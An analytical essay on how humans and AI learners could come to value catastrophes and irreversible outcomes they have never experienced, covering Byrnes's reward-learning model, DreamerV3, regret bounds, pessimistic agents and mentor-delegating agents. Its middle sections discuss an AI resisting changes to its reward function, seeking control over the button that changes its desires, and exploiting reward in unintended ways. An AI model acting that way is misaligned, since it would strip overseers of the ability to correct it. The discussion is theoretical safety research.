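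He concludes that a brain-like agent judges plans by its current weights rather than by the reward it expects to receive, even if its world model predicts a reward quite different from the value those weights assign.

Cocaine is a vivid example, but an unusual one because it acts directly on the dopamine system. A first dose may therefore change a person's values more than any ordinary experience would. The comparison between people who have used cocaine and people who have only read about it shows that reading cannot change values the way the drug does, but this doesn't establish that people generally learn little about value from hearsay.

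Hearsay can also affect behaviour without changing any weights. One of Byrnes's readers pointed out that an AI playing a video game can avoid an enemy it has never lost to if it values winning and predicts that the enemy would stop it. Byrnes agreed that an agent with goals of this kind will act to protect them. Hearing that cocaine produces intense feelings does not motivate him, but hearing that it would make him lose his friends would activate a concept with a large negative weight. A description can therefore give an untested outcome a value if it mentions something the listener already cares about. This would explain why a patient takes foul-tasting medicine when a doctor says the disease could kill her, even though she has no experience of dying.

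### How "doom" becomes bad

"P(doom)" is a person's estimate of the probability that AI will lead to a catastrophe for humanity. In an online discussion, a reader suggested to Byrnes that someone who chooses between two plans by working out which one reduces this probability more is not relying on the value function. Byrnes disagreed, saying that the world model supplies the fact that plan A reduces the probability more than plan B does, but the judgement that a lower probability is better comes from the value function. The reader then asked how a value function could ever learn that a high probability of doom is bad.

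Byrnes suggested two ways a person could come to see doom as bad. First, some implications of doom connect to innate rewards. She might imagine that a robot apocalypse would be physically painful, or that it would end friendship and the pleasure of satisfying her curiosity. Second, she may copy people she admires. If a teacher she looks up to tells her that something is bad, she may go on believing it long after the course is over, because she gets innate reward from imagining herself as someone who would impress him. Both can operate at once, and the mixture may differ between people.

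Admiration matters here because people don't copy everyone. Byrnes says you are more likely to take up skateboarding if someone you admire does, and less likely if someone you despise does. If you were simply imitating people, you would be more likely to take it up in both cases.

Byrnes does not think that any goal can become motivating in this way. If he defined "my utility" as the fraction of shirts on Earth with an odd number of buttons, he could work out how to increase it, but he would see no point in doing so. The reader wondered whether a person trained to enjoy careful thinking might pursue any goal at all, as long as it required plenty of careful thinking. Byrnes answered that the value function never stops learning. He described a woman who has always liked jazz but is now clinically depressed. She puts some on, gets no pleasure, turns it off, and learns that there is no point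 in playing it while she is in this mood. Enjoyment of careful thinking would fade in the same way if reward stopped following it.

The woman's sense that doom is bad doesn't fade like the appeal of jazz, even though doom never arrives to confirm it. If she got this value by copying, it must last because the social reward keeps coming. Each time she discusses doom with people who share her concern, or imagines doing so, innate circuitry can reward her for treating it as bad, which acts as a ground-truth check on the value. She gets plenty of these checks, but they depend on her audience and would be the same if doom were really ten times worse than she thinks. Among people who laughed at the subject, the same thought might bring negative reward. Her value could match her friends' opinion perfectly and still be badly wrong about the catastrophe.

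### Long-term goals

Byrnes calls this social reward Approval Reward in *6 reasons why "alignment-is-hard" discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa* (2025). He thinks it drives most human long-term planning. It is strongest when two people are paying attention to each other and one can see that the other is pleased or displeased. It then generalises to situations where the other person is absent and one only imagines what they would think. Byrnes estimates that it produces reward signals thousands of times a day in most people.

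Byrnes gives the example of an 18-year-old who plans to become a doctor in 15 years and signs up for a chemistry class. Any ordinary discount factor would shrink a reward that far off to almost nothing, and she has never been a doctor, so TD learning has had no such reward to pass back to the chemistry class. Something must be motivating her now, and Byrnes claims it is almost always approval, real or imagined.

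Another example is a man who saves for three months to buy a car. According to Byrnes, the man already finds saving rewarding, even though he seems to be accepting discomfort now for pleasure later. He is proud of his plan, and the pleasure of telling his friends how it is going, or of imagining telling them, outweighs the discomfort of spending less.

In a May 2025 update, Byrnes stated as a general rule that a person who wants to do something either has a continuing history of getting innate reward within about a second of doing it, or is consciously thinking of the goal it leads to, as when someone thinks of a sweater while climbing the stairs to get it. A distant result can therefore motivate people directly while they have it in mind. Byrnes considers this normal for small errands but rare for plans that take years.

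Byrnes's evidence is mainly about how people react when the approval is missing. Earning to give means taking a highly paid job to give much of the money to charity. Byrnes says that if you describe this to most people, they assume the person is lying and really wants the job for its perks and status. He adds that it has become more common over the past decade, probably because there is now a community that admires it.

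That is suggestive, but it shows what observers believe about motives, and they may be mistaken. The community may also have recruited people by telling them how much good a donation can do. The premise that people want to be admired has independent support. *Is the Desire for Status a Fundamental Human Motive?* (Anderson, Hildreth and Howland, 2015) reviewed several bodies of research and found that people's well-being, self-esteem and health appear to depend on the respect and admiration they get from others. But a man can want respect and still save for a car because he is tired of waiting for the bus. To find out which motive keeps him saving, an experimenter would have to change the approval he gets while keeping the prospect of the car the same.

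The reader who asked about doom accepted that his motivation to work on AI risk was probably social. But he argued that his estimates of what would help determined which project he chose, and that such choices together produce long-term results. Social approval could explain why someone works hard to prevent a catastrophe without explaining why she backs one plan over another.

If Byrnes is right, people can pursue a distant outcome for decades without having an accurate value for it. For example, a forester who will not live to see his oaks felled may plant them because his neighbours think well of people who plant trees. Their reactions then regularly test the value he places on planting, though he never learns how the timber turns out. This works well if the neighbours' opinion reflects what earlier generations learned from their harvests, and badly if that opinion has always been wrong.

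The source of approval can also change. One commenter on Byrnes's post described replacing the imagined person whose approval had mattered with a fictional character they chose themselves. The commenter had been too selfless, but began to feel proud of acts that brought personal benefit, and was hardly affected by the deaths of loved ones. This is a single anonymous account, and it fits the theory only in part, because the commenter still dreaded such deaths. In Byrnes's model, dread should weaken when the dreaded events repeatedly turn out less bad than expected, as the woman's liking for jazz did.

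### Two exceptions to learning by doing

Another reader doubted that values built from past rewards would produce sensible behaviour in unfamiliar situations. Byrnes replied that a continual learner does not stay in unfamiliar situations for long, because reward updates its values once it does something new. He allowed two exceptions: irreversible actions, and states that the agent deliberately leaves unexplored, as when someone refuses an addictive drug because she does not want to become a person who craves it.

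These exceptions don't cover rare outcomes, such as the accident that the walker on the railway line would have survived but never had. Delayed outcomes are a problem too, because in Byrnes's first approximation to credit assignment, the thought active at the moment of reward gets the credit. Acting therefore corrects a value only if the right concept is active when the consequence comes. Some delays are handled specially. Nausea makes people averse to tastes from a few hours earlier, apparently because the neurons involved stay in a marked state for that long. But nothing comparable connects a bankruptcy to a signature twenty years before. If the bankrupt man remembers signing and blames it, he will learn something useful, but if he is thinking about his broker instead, the value he placed on signing will go uncorrected.

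### Sign, size and scope

Innate reward has a fair amount of influence on whether people see a catastrophe as good or bad. Most people associate catastrophes with pain, fear and loss, all of which innate circuitry treats as bad, so we should expect most people to rate catastrophe as bad wherever they grew up. There will be exceptions, as in the invented example, where forests made extinction mildly attractive. Byrnes also thinks that innate social circuitry can make an enemy's suffering feel acceptable or even good, so people could give a positive value to a catastrophe that seems likely to fall mainly on their enemies.

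The size of the value is much less settled. Byrnes argues that nearly all humans have the same kinds of innate drive, but that the relative strengths vary substantially from person to person. Suppose the woman in the example has a brother whose weight for losing friends is −2, where hers is −8. He scores the painful war at −10.6, compared with her −16. If they both score the effort and ridicule involved in preventing the war at −12, she will find the plan worthwhile and he will not, although they agree that the war would be terrible.

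The score also does not grow in proportion to the number of victims. The reader in the doom discussion observed that the thought of saving 1,000 lives does not have 1,000 times the valence of saving one. A linear sum would produce this result if a concept's activation has an upper limit. If "losing friends" has a weight of −8 and its activation cannot exceed 1, it can never lower the score by more than 8, however many friends a person stands to lose. A war that kills ten million people and one that kills a billion may activate the same concepts to the same degree and so get the same score. The woman may know that the second war is a hundred times larger, but in Byrnes's model this knowledge can affect the score only through a concept that already has a weight, such as "what a sensible person would worry about". Some of his critics reply that people account for such differences through explicit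 calculation in the world model.

Asking people how bad a catastrophe would be may not reveal how much weight they give it. Byrnes points out that when someone announces a value, she is thinking mostly about the announcement, including how her listeners will take it, and less about the catastrophe itself. Even a sincere answer can reflect what her friends approve of more than what she would give up to prevent a war.

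The range of cases a value covers depends partly on accidents of learning. Byrnes notes that once the brain has found one concept that predicts a reward well, the prediction error disappears, so other concepts that would have predicted it equally well gain no value. Suppose two men acquire a horror of nuclear war from the same films, but one attaches the horror to the concept "nuclear" and the other to "bomb". They will react the same way to every film but disagree about whether to build a nuclear power station, and their rewards so far don't show which of them has generalised correctly.

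In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025), Byrnes discusses the equivalent problem for AI, using "sculpting" to mean letting reward reshape what the agent wants. He expects the main problem with too much sculpting to be that the agent earns reward in ways its programmers did not intend. With too little, he expects problems from path-dependence, in which the order of experiences affects the result, and from the difficulty of extending a concept to cases unlike those it came from. If an outcome ends the agent's learning, reward comes too late to sculpt the value the agent places on the outcome itself, so only the problems of too little sculpting can affect that value.

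Reflecting on hard cases may make people's values more consistent. Someone whose compassion began as an innate reaction to crying faces can ask whether it should extend to animals, AI systems or teddy bears. But Byrnes doubts that reflection leads everyone to the same answer. When a person comes to like a new way of thinking, it changes how she reflects from then on, so the outcome may depend on the order in which ideas occur to her, or she may keep returning to earlier views without settling on one. He expects the outcomes to differ even among ordinary people, because their drives differ in strength.

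This leaves it unclear what would make such a value mistaken. The walker overrates her shortcut if she values it above the reward she would receive over many crossings, even if she never crosses often enough to find out. Human extinction has no such standard, because nobody would be left to receive reward. Byrnes's theory can explain how a person came to rate extinction at −16, but she can't use it to tell whether that is too low or too high.

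## The view that knowledge of the world supplies the missing value

The woman who rates extinction at −16 might be able to check that score without living through an extinction. If she knows what extinction would end, and already values those things accurately, she can calculate how bad it would be. On this view, only some basic values have to be tested by experience, and the rest can be calculated from them using knowledge of causes and effects.

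### Losing all the hit points

The reader who told Byrnes about an AI avoiding an unfamiliar enemy in a video game was arguing for this view. The reader had first wondered whether an AI would let its programmers change its reward function, since it might know that the change would frustrate its goals but not mind, as with Byrnes and cocaine. The reader then offered the video game as a counterexample. A character in the game dies when it runs out of hit points. The AI has never experienced this, but if it values winning, it will still act to prevent an attack that would reduce its hit points to zero.

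Suppose "winning" has a weight of +10, and the world model predicts a 70 per cent chance of winning if the character hides and 10 per cent if it fights. If the activation of "winning" matches these probabilities, hiding scores 7 and fighting scores 1. "Zero hit points" needs no weight of its own. The AI avoids reaching zero because that rules out winning, and past games have tested the weight on winning.

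The reader concluded that the cocaine comparison fails, and that an AI would resist most changes to its reward function but welcome any that helped it achieve its existing goals. Byrnes agreed that, other things equal, an AI with preferences about future outcomes would want to take control of the button that changes its desires. Such an AI could strongly oppose an event it had never experienced.

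Much of what people think about death fits this argument. A mother who wants to see her children grow up has a reason to avoid death once she knows that the dead see nothing. Her death is then as bad as the loss of everything she would have valued, and a textbook learner reaches the same result by giving the terminal state a value of zero. But this argument gives no reason to avoid death to someone who expects nothing good from the rest of her life.

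The argument also works only for outcomes the agent has thought of. Byrnes holds that people can't like or dislike something they have never conceived of. When a reader asked him about someone who loves two species of cat and has never heard of a third, Byrnes answered that she neither likes nor dislikes the third species, but would like it if she thought of it. In the same way, nobody in 1900 assigned a negative value to nuclear winter, because nobody had the concept.

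Another commenter tried to avoid relying on particular goals such as winning. On this account, people are born without a concept of death but with a general drive for empowerment, meaning the ability to influence what happens next. They recognise death as terrible as soon as they understand it. Researchers measure empowerment in bits. If the results of actions are certain, an agent that can bring about any of n distinguishable states has log₂ n bits. An agent with eight such states has 3 bits, and one with a single state, such as a dead agent, has log₂ 1 = 0.

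A child learns from everyday experience how bad it is to lose some control, and could extend that value to losing all control. But a permanent coma would then be exactly as bad as death, and the drive provides no value for what happens to other people afterwards. The commenter thought advanced AI would almost unavoidably need such drives, and that the drives would be completely unsafe without others to restrain them.

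### Calculation where feelings are too crude

An agent choosing between hiding and fighting needs to know only which is better, but to decide how much to give up to prevent a catastrophe, it also needs to know how bad the catastrophe would be. The value function is poor at estimating how good or bad an outcome is. The reader who asked Byrnes how doom becomes bad argued that highly capable agents get these amounts from explicit estimates of expected utility, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. Saving 1,000 lives may not feel 1,000 times as good as saving one, but the world model can multiply the value of one life by 1,000.

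The essay *On expected utility, part 2* shows how someone could reach a large value through a series of small judgements. Option A saves one life for certain, and option B offers a 1 per cent chance of saving 1,000. Suppose you are always indifferent between saving x lives for certain and a coin flip that saves either 2x lives or nobody. Saving one life for certain is then as good as a 1/2 chance of saving two, which is as good as a 1/4 chance of saving four. After seven flips, A is as good as a chance of about 0.8 per cent of saving 128 lives. B offers a higher chance of saving more people, so you should prefer B to A. The essay defends this kind of reasoning by showing that someone who refuses it can waste money, paying to swap one lottery ticket for another before a coin lands and, half the time, paying again to swap back.

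Three more flips make A as good as a 1 in 1,024 chance of saving 1,024 lives. By this measure, 1,024 lives are worth 1,024 times as much as one. But this result depends on the indifference assumed at the start. Someone who thinks saving 1,024 people is no better than saving 512 will refuse the tenth flip, without making any mistake in arithmetic. She might change her mind if she were convinced that every life counts equally, but that conviction is itself a value she would have to get from somewhere.

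Explicit reasoning can also expose conflicting values. Byrnes imagines a prizewinner choosing between pairs of three prizes: five lovely plates, the same five plus ten ugly ones, and five plates that are just all right. She prefers the larger set to the five lovely plates because it contains more. But she prefers the ordinary plates to the larger set because their average quality is higher, and the lovely plates to the ordinary ones for the same reason, so her preferences are circular. As far as Byrnes knows, nobody has run this exact experiment, but he expects clever people and machines to fix such circles when they notice them. Changing any one of the three preferences would fix this one, though, and consistency alone doesn't determine which to change. A person could likewise make all her judgements about extinction consistent and still have the wrong value for it.

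The reader also proposed how an agent could come to rely on calculation. Sometimes the agent asks itself what its goals are, or whether a plan would really achieve them, and the answers reveal problems that its value function missed. Its plans improve, so the value function learns to favour asking. Because the world model's estimates predict later valence better than the value function's own, the value function gradually learns to copy them. For a long project, the world model would work backwards from the value of the final goal, assigning each subgoal a value based on how much it helps. The value function would then supply motivation in proportion to that value. The reader argued that the agent is then pursuing goals that it stores as beliefs in its world model.

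Byrnes accepted that someone's world model can contain the concept "this has high expected utility", and that she will act on it if the concept acquires a positive weight. But he thought reward does have a strong, direct influence on what she counts as high utility. As with doom, he held that the world model determines only what is true, and that what counts as good still comes from reward. He also thought that not every subgoal needs its own assigned value. Someone in the middle of a long procedure can be motivated simply by the thought "I'm following the instructions", without keeping all the steps in mind.

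The reader then dropped his suggestion that an agent trained to enjoy careful thinking would keep enjoying it whatever goal it served. He agreed with Byrnes that a continual learner would lose that enjoyment once the thinking stopped leading to reward, but he still argued that impressive long-term planning relies mostly on explicit estimates.

The two positions are compatible for ordinary projects, where an agent that adopts a bad goal through calculation will eventually be disappointed by the results. But Byrnes's reply relies on reward to correct the mistake. If an agent uses a badly mistaken value to calculate that an irreversible action has high expected utility, it may get no disappointing reward until after it has acted.

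### Learning from imagined experience

Engineers have built agents that use a model of the world to produce extra training experience. Sutton proposed an early design, called Dyna, in 1990. After each real step, the agent updates its values as usual and records which state and reward followed its action. It then picks some earlier states and actions at random, looks up what followed them, and applies the same update again as if it had just repeated them. In a maze example from Sutton and Barto's textbook, an agent without these extra updates takes about 25 episodes to perform close to its best, while one that makes 50 of them after every real step takes about three.

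This version of Dyna can only repeat situations it has already encountered. DreamerV3, which Danijar Hafner and colleagues described in *Nature* in 2025, uses neural networks to generate new ones. It first acts in the real environment, usually a game or simulation, and stores its observations, actions and rewards. It uses these records to learn to compress each observation into a state and to predict the next state from the current state and action. It also learns to predict the reward in each state and whether the episode will continue.

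The agent then picks a stored state and imagines 15 steps forward from it, choosing an action at each step and using each predicted state to predict the next. Some of these states may be unlike any it has visited. The reward predictor scores them, and the value function trains on the scores. In simplified form, the value of the starting state, s₀, moves towards this target:

r̂₁ + γr̂₂ + … + γ¹⁴r̂₁₅ + γ¹⁵V(s₁₅)

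Each r̂ is a predicted reward, and V(s₁₅) is the value function's estimate for the last imagined state. DreamerV3 uses γ = 0.997, so that estimate keeps about 96 per cent of its weight (0.997¹⁵), and the agent still relies on bootstrapping for anything more than 15 steps ahead. Finally, the agent shifts towards actions with higher values and returns to the real environment for more data. With one set of settings, DreamerV3 learned more than 150 tasks. It was the first system to collect diamonds in Minecraft from scratch, without human examples.

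The walker at the railway line, who might cross for a lifetime without an accident, could use the same method. If she reads in a newspaper how often crossings end in an accident, she can imagine a million crossings, including the accidents, without being harmed. Her world model lets her learn from accidents even though they are rare and irreversible.

However, she still has to decide how bad each imagined accident is. Suppose her reward predictor, which has learned from bruises and one broken wrist, values an accident at −20,000 when its true value is −100,000. Accidents then subtract 2 per crossing instead of 10, and the shortcut seems to be worth 3 when it is really worth −5. Imagining ten million crossings would only bring her estimate closer to 3.

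The reward predictor still lacks a ground-truth check for outcomes the agent has never experienced. Hafner and colleagues treat this predictor as part of the world model, but only real reward corrects it. Watching what happens is not enough, as it would be for a prediction about how a ball bounces. In Minecraft, DreamerV3 gets a reward at each of twelve milestones, ending with the diamond. Until it mines its first diamond, the reward predictor has no example of how much a diamond is worth. The agent has to reach one by building on earlier milestones and trying things out, and the real reward can then correct the predictor. People cannot learn about their own death this way, because they would not survive to learn from it.

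An agent can avoid this problem if it has access to the true reward function and can apply it to imagined states. The rules of Go determine the winner of any finished game, including games nobody has played, so a Go program can test its values in simulation. In Byrnes's model, people can do something similar, because innate circuitry sometimes responds to thoughts. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, he writes that he would feel real displeasure at the suffering of aliens too far away ever to affect him. But his innate circuitry has no built-in way to recognise those aliens. He thinks it relies on a learned detector trained on people who were physically present. If the detector fails to respond to some unfamiliar kind of suffering, imagining that suffering will not produce the reward that would correct the mistake.

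### Moral judgement learned from culture

An agent could also learn from other people's values. Language models train on a huge amount of text in which people judge wars, famines and imagined futures, and some of Byrnes's critics think this training already lets the models judge cases that nobody has experienced.

The argument arose in replies to the same post. Byrnes had warned about how an AI given a desire for "human flourishing" would handle situations unlike any it had known. A person deciding whether some strange future would count as flourishing thinks about it from different angles and notices whether it seems good to her. Byrnes believes she is consulting her innate reactions, and that this is why the concept seems to apply so easily to new cases. An AI without those reactions would have only its learned associations with the phrase, so he expects it to make blatant mistakes.

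One commenter answered that Anthropic's language model Claude Opus could already use moral intuitions to reason in detail about somewhat unfamiliar cases. The commenter attributed these intuitions to similar cases in its training text, to people's discussions of morality, and to later training on AI feedback guided by written principles. The commenter argued that people also learn much of their morality from culture. For most of history, almost nobody objected to slavery, even among people who saw slaves suffer every day, so innate compassion was evidently not enough. Later thinkers used explicit reasoning to extend compassion to more people. Some people now find these ideas compelling because they have encountered them often enough to change their value functions.

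A second commenter guessed that, after a day's reflection, Byrnes's opinion of a possible future would be closer to Claude 4 Opus's than to most people's. The commenter hoped that much longer reflection would bring most people closer to Byrnes than to the model, because human innate rewards are mostly shared, but put the probability of this at only 0.7. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, first written for colleagues at Anthropic, compares what Claude 3 Opus and a median human would want after extensive learning and reflection, and judges the choice between them to be close. These are informed impressions, and none comes from a test on cases known to be new to the model.

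Byrnes had expected such an objection and cited an essay by Beren Millidge that argues for it. He replied that strange science-fiction scenarios are not really new to language models, because the internet is full of science fiction and people's reactions to it. A truly new case would be as unfamiliar as today's world would be to an ancient Egyptian. The first commenter pointed out that people may not cope well with such cases either. An ancient Egyptian would probably disapprove of modern morality because hardly anyone now worships Ra, and further reflection might not change his mind.

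In his answer to that commenter, Byrnes accepted that language models as used in 2025 were basically fine, and credited this mainly to their imitation of human writing. He argues in *Foom & Doom 2* that when a language model's output helps to accomplish something impressive, the explanation is almost always that a human would have produced it in similar circumstances. A brain-like AI, he says, would produce the same output because it was part of a plan that the AI wanted to carry out. In *Self-dialogue*, he adds that a language model, after its initial training on text, outputs exactly what it expects to see.

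This lets a language model turn knowledge of people's values directly into behaviour. If it predicts that a thoughtful person would condemn a plan, it can write the condemnation without a value function. A brain-like agent could make the same prediction and not care, because the prediction would affect its plans only through a concept with a positive or negative weight. Sensible verdicts from language models are therefore weak evidence about what a brain-like agent would want. They are better evidence about future language models, but Byrnes expects reinforcement learning to shape those models more and imitation to shape them less. He also expects competition to favour AIs that are more aggressive and more willing to bend rules.

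Byrnes thinks culture spreads because people copy those they admire, and that moral movements draw on innate motives such as compassion, justice and spite. This explains why people had any compassion that reformers could extend. But the slavery example still counts against relying on innate reward alone, because slave owners presumably had much the same innate drives as people today, and those drives did not settle whose suffering mattered. Byrnes allowed that where people end up may be underdetermined. After thinking about the comment for several days, he added that he might have been wrong about why "human flourishing" seems to apply so easily to new cases.

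A model that agrees with people about familiar cases may still choose badly when it searches for something better. *Terrified Comments on Corrigibility in Claude's Constitution* doubts that language models' concepts match human ones precisely enough to remain reliable under a determined search of this kind. Suppose people would score a social change of size x at x − x²/100, and a model scores it at x. For changes no larger than 5, the two scores never differ by more than 0.25, so comparing them would be reassuring. But if the model can choose any change up to 200, it will choose 200, which people would score at −200.

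The commenter who raised the slavery example knew of no general solution for cases this new, except to be conservative and freeze both the agent's values and the concepts they depend on.

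## The view that caution or outside help must replace the missing check

Learning theorists also recommend caution, and their argument applies to any learner, however it forms its values. If a learner can make mistakes it cannot undo, its own experience cannot guarantee good results. It also needs knowledge it did not gain by trial, a cautious rule for acting without that knowledge, or somebody to ask.

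### Two worlds that look the same

Suppose a machine earns its owner 1 a day and has a button that nobody has ever pressed. In one world, pressing the button breaks the machine for good. In another, it makes the machine earn 2 a day forever. Until she presses the button, every day is the same in both worlds, so she cannot learn which one she is in just by running the machine.

Say she will own the machine for T days and presses the button after τ days. In the bad world, she would have done best never to press it and to earn T. She earns τ instead, so she loses T − τ. In the good world, she should have pressed it at once and earned 2T. She earns τ + 2(T − τ), so she loses τ. The two losses always add up to the same amount:

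(T − τ) + τ = T

One of the two losses must therefore be at least T/2. If T is 1,000 and she presses after 300 days, she loses 700 in the bad world and 300 in the good one. If she never presses, she loses nothing in the bad world and 1,000 in the good one. Tossing a coin doesn't help. She has the same information in both worlds, so her chance of pressing on any given day is the same in both, and her average losses still add up to T.

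Theorists call this kind of loss regret, meaning the difference between what the best policy would have collected and what the learner collects. By the usual standard, a learner succeeds if its regret grows more slowly than T, so that its average loss per day falls towards zero. Here, in at least one of the two worlds, the average loss never falls below half a day's original earnings.

Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, describes a version with two possible environments and no action that is safe in both. In the first environment, one action gives a reward of 1 on every step, and the other leads to a state where the reward is 0 for ever. In the second, the two actions are swapped. The learner must choose before it has seen anything, so no algorithm does well in both. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for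 Help*, call this the "Heaven or Hell" problem.

Most published guarantees rely on assumptions that avoid the problem. Some theorists consider only environments without traps, or reset the learner after each episode. Others compare the learner only with what it could still achieve from its current position. Plaut and colleagues point out that an agent in Hell is a success by that standard, because every action there is equally bad. Kosoy adds that algorithms built to do well across a wide enough range of trap-free environments will eventually enter every trap they encounter, because they keep trying actions at random.

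The owner of the machine could do better if she had read the manual. If she believes that the button has a 10 per cent chance of breaking the machine, pressing it at once is worth an average of 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 a day, against 1 for leaving it alone. So the argument is compatible with the view that knowledge of the world can supply a missing value. But that knowledge must come from something other than her own trials, and if the true figure is 90 per cent, she will find out only by pressing the button. Even an accurate manual, like the walker's newspaper, would not correct a mistaken view of how bad the outcome would be.

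### Exploring until something goes wrong

A learner with unlimited time might at least hope to end up acting well, whatever it loses on the way. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, show why this hope is dangerous. They consider agents that are asymptotically optimal, which in its strong form means that

V\*(h) − V(h) → 0

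with probability 1, in every environment whose probabilities a computer could calculate. Here h is everything that has happened to the agent so far, V(h) is the reward it can expect from now on, and V\*(h) is the most that any policy could expect from the same position. The standard is lenient about the past, since an agent in a trap meets it by doing as well as anyone could in that trap. It is demanding in another way, because the agent must meet it in all those environments without knowing which one it is in.

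The proof needs one assumption, which the paper calls No Heaven. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and no course of action in the real environment leads towards near-maximal reward for ever. The agent can therefore never permanently give up on any plan a computer could carry out, as long as the occasion for it keeps recurring.

One of the three authors wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely and never tried, but it bothered him that he might be missing something wonderful. Suppose an agent in his position never jumps. Its experience is equally consistent with the real world and with a world in which the first jump brings maximal reward forever. In the second world, the agent does permanently worse than it could, so it is not asymptotically optimal in every world. The same is true if it jumps ten times and then stops, because the reward might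 come only on the eleventh jump, so an agent that meets the standard must keep jumping.

Suppose that some plan has at least a 1 in 1,000 chance of destroying the agent each time, and that the agent keeps getting recognisable opportunities to try it. Its chance of surviving is at most 37 per cent after 1,000 attempts and about 1 in 22,000 after 10,000. Since it will make infinitely many attempts, it will be destroyed with probability 1. It can escape only if the opportunities stop, so that no plan gives it a lasting chance of destroying itself. Cohen and colleagues call an agent without such opportunities incapacitated, because anything that acts freely in the real world could destroy itself if it tried. They note that even a pen gives a person that ability.

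The theorem gives no date for the disaster, and it applies only to agents that aim to become optimal in every computable environment. An agent can drop that aim. AIXI, a theoretical agent that weights every computable world by its probability, is not asymptotically optimal and may stop exploring. In a simple example, one action always gives a reward of 0.5, and the other gives 0 until some unknown date and 1 from then on. The agent starts with a 50 per cent belief that the date will never come. With a discount factor of 0.9, trying the second action once at the start raises its expected reward from 0.5 to 0.59 per step. If it tries that action at step 100 and gets nothing, it puts the chance that the date will ever come at 1 in 103. Another try would then be worth at most 0.46, so it stops.

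That agent may permanently miss out on doubling its income, as an agent subject to the hot stove effect would, but it has judged the risk sensibly given its starting beliefs. If those beliefs are badly wrong, it will stop too soon or too late, and it may get no chance to correct them.

### Planning for the worst plausible world

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, design an agent that avoids some disasters nobody has described to it. The agent keeps a list of possible world models, each with a probability that it updates from experience. It considers only the most probable models, adding them in order until their combined probability exceeds a chosen threshold β. It then follows the policy whose worst-case expected reward across these models is highest.

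Suppose an agent has three models, and a familiar route is worth 0.6 in all of them. A new route is worth 0.9 in the first model, which has a probability of 90 per cent, and 0.7 in the second, which has 6 per cent. In the third, which has 4 per cent, the new route leads to disaster and is worth 0. An agent that averages over the models values the new route at about 0.85 and takes it. A pessimist with β = 0.95 also takes it, because the first two models cover 96 per cent of its belief and the new route is worth at least 0.7 in both. With β = 0.97, the pessimist must include the third model, so its worst case for the new route is 0 and it stays on the familiar one.

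The guarantee concerns events that have never happened. For any such event that a computer could recognise within set limits of time and memory, imagine a twin of the true world that behaves identically until the event occurs and pays 0 for ever afterwards. Since the event has not occurred, the agent's experience can't count against the twin any more than against the true world. As long as the twin is among the models the agent considers, the worst case of causing the event is 0, so the agent will choose something else. The probability that it never causes the event for the first time on its own initiative is at least

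1 − (1 − β)/w

where w is the probability that the agent gave the twin at the start. Cohen and Hutter summarise the result as "pessimists respect precedent".

The agent needs no accurate value for the catastrophe, because the twin world supplies the lowest value possible. The designers don't have to define the catastrophe either, but they do have to choose β, and a safe choice depends on w. If w is 0.001, then β = 0.99999 gives a 99 per cent guarantee, but β = 0.99 gives none, because the formula comes out below zero. Designers who cannot describe a catastrophe will struggle to work out w, the agent's belief in the catastrophe's twin world. They can raise w by letting a trusted person choose the actions for an initial period, during which the agent discards many false models.

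For an agent this cautious, every action may have a worst case of 0. Cohen and Hutter cite experiments by Gaskett (2003) in which extreme pessimism did more harm than good. Their own agent avoids paralysis by deferring to a mentor, either a person or an existing policy that its designers trust. It also defers, with some randomness, when it estimates that the mentor might earn much more than its own pessimistic plan would. In the long run, it earns at least as much reward as the mentor would, and the probability that it defers falls to zero.

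The agent also doesn't have to imitate the mentor's mistakes. If the mentor tosses a fair coin to choose between an action that gives a reward of 1 and another that gives 0.5, the agent learns to choose the better action more than half the time, however high β is.

The rule does not distinguish a first disaster from a first success. With enough pessimism, the agent will probably treat causing any unprecedented event as worthless, including the first cure for a disease, unless the mentor causes it first. The protection also ends once the event has happened, so if the mentor takes a terrible risk and no harm follows, the rule no longer keeps the agent from taking the same risk. The method is also an ideal, because no computer could carry out the calculation except for very simple sets of models.

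### Leaving the dangerous choices to an adviser

Cohen and colleagues observe that children do much of their exploring under supervision. Parents try to limit the danger to injuries like a broken arm, rather than a broken neck, until the child knows enough to judge for herself which risks are too great.

Their own remedy is an agent, Mentee, that never explores by itself. It hands control to a mentor when it expects to learn a lot from watching, and otherwise takes the action it currently estimates to be best. Because it has only a finite amount to learn, it hands over less often as time passes, and its rewards eventually match or exceed the mentor's. The researchers tried it in a ten-by-ten grid where each square had a 20 per cent chance of holding a permanent trap. The mentor knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. Mentee handed over on about 7 per cent of steps and collected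 more reward than the mentor and than three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. The guarantee covers only Mentee's exploration, so it may still enter a trap through misplaced confidence in its route.

Kosoy closes this gap with stronger assumptions. Her agent starts with a finite list of hypotheses, each describing how the world works and how the adviser behaves. She assumes that the adviser never enters a trap and that, in every state, it has at least a small probability of choosing the best action. The agent draws a hypothesis at random, weighted by its current beliefs, and follows the policy that would be best if that hypothesis were true. Before each action, it checks whether any hypothesis it still considers plausible implies that the adviser would never take that action in the current state. If so, the action might be a trap, and the agent lets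 the adviser choose.

The adviser can be quite unskilled. In a world without traps, someone who picks actions at random would qualify, though an agent that always delegated to him would never do well. Kosoy's agent can do better because it observes the result of each of his choices, and its average reward approaches the best possible over a long enough horizon.

The number of delegations grows with the fourth root of the planning horizon, which is roughly 1/(1 − γ) steps. If the horizon becomes 10,000 times longer, the agent may need ten times as many delegations. Its total regret may grow a thousandfold, so its average regret per step falls to a tenth. Making the list of hypotheses 100 times longer multiplies both bounds by about 1,000. Kosoy also assumes a finite number of states, so the agent can meet the same situation again and use what it learned there.

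The adviser may never have experienced the catastrophe either, but for Kosoy's purposes the adviser only has to avoid causing it. A pilot can teach someone to land without ever having crashed. Cohen and Hutter suggest that demonstrating may even be safer than supervising, because a mentor might never stumble into some complicated disaster himself, yet not step in when the agent is heading for it because he fails to recognise it.

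The objection has more force when the situation is new to everybody. If a nuclear reactor shows a combination of alarms that no operator has seen, the agent will delegate to an operator who has to guess. Thirty years without an accident are little evidence that he will guess correctly. If he chooses a trap, he never met the condition that Kosoy's theorem places on the adviser. Delegation depends on someone already having the missing knowledge, or habits that embody it.

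### Asking for help in unfamiliar situations

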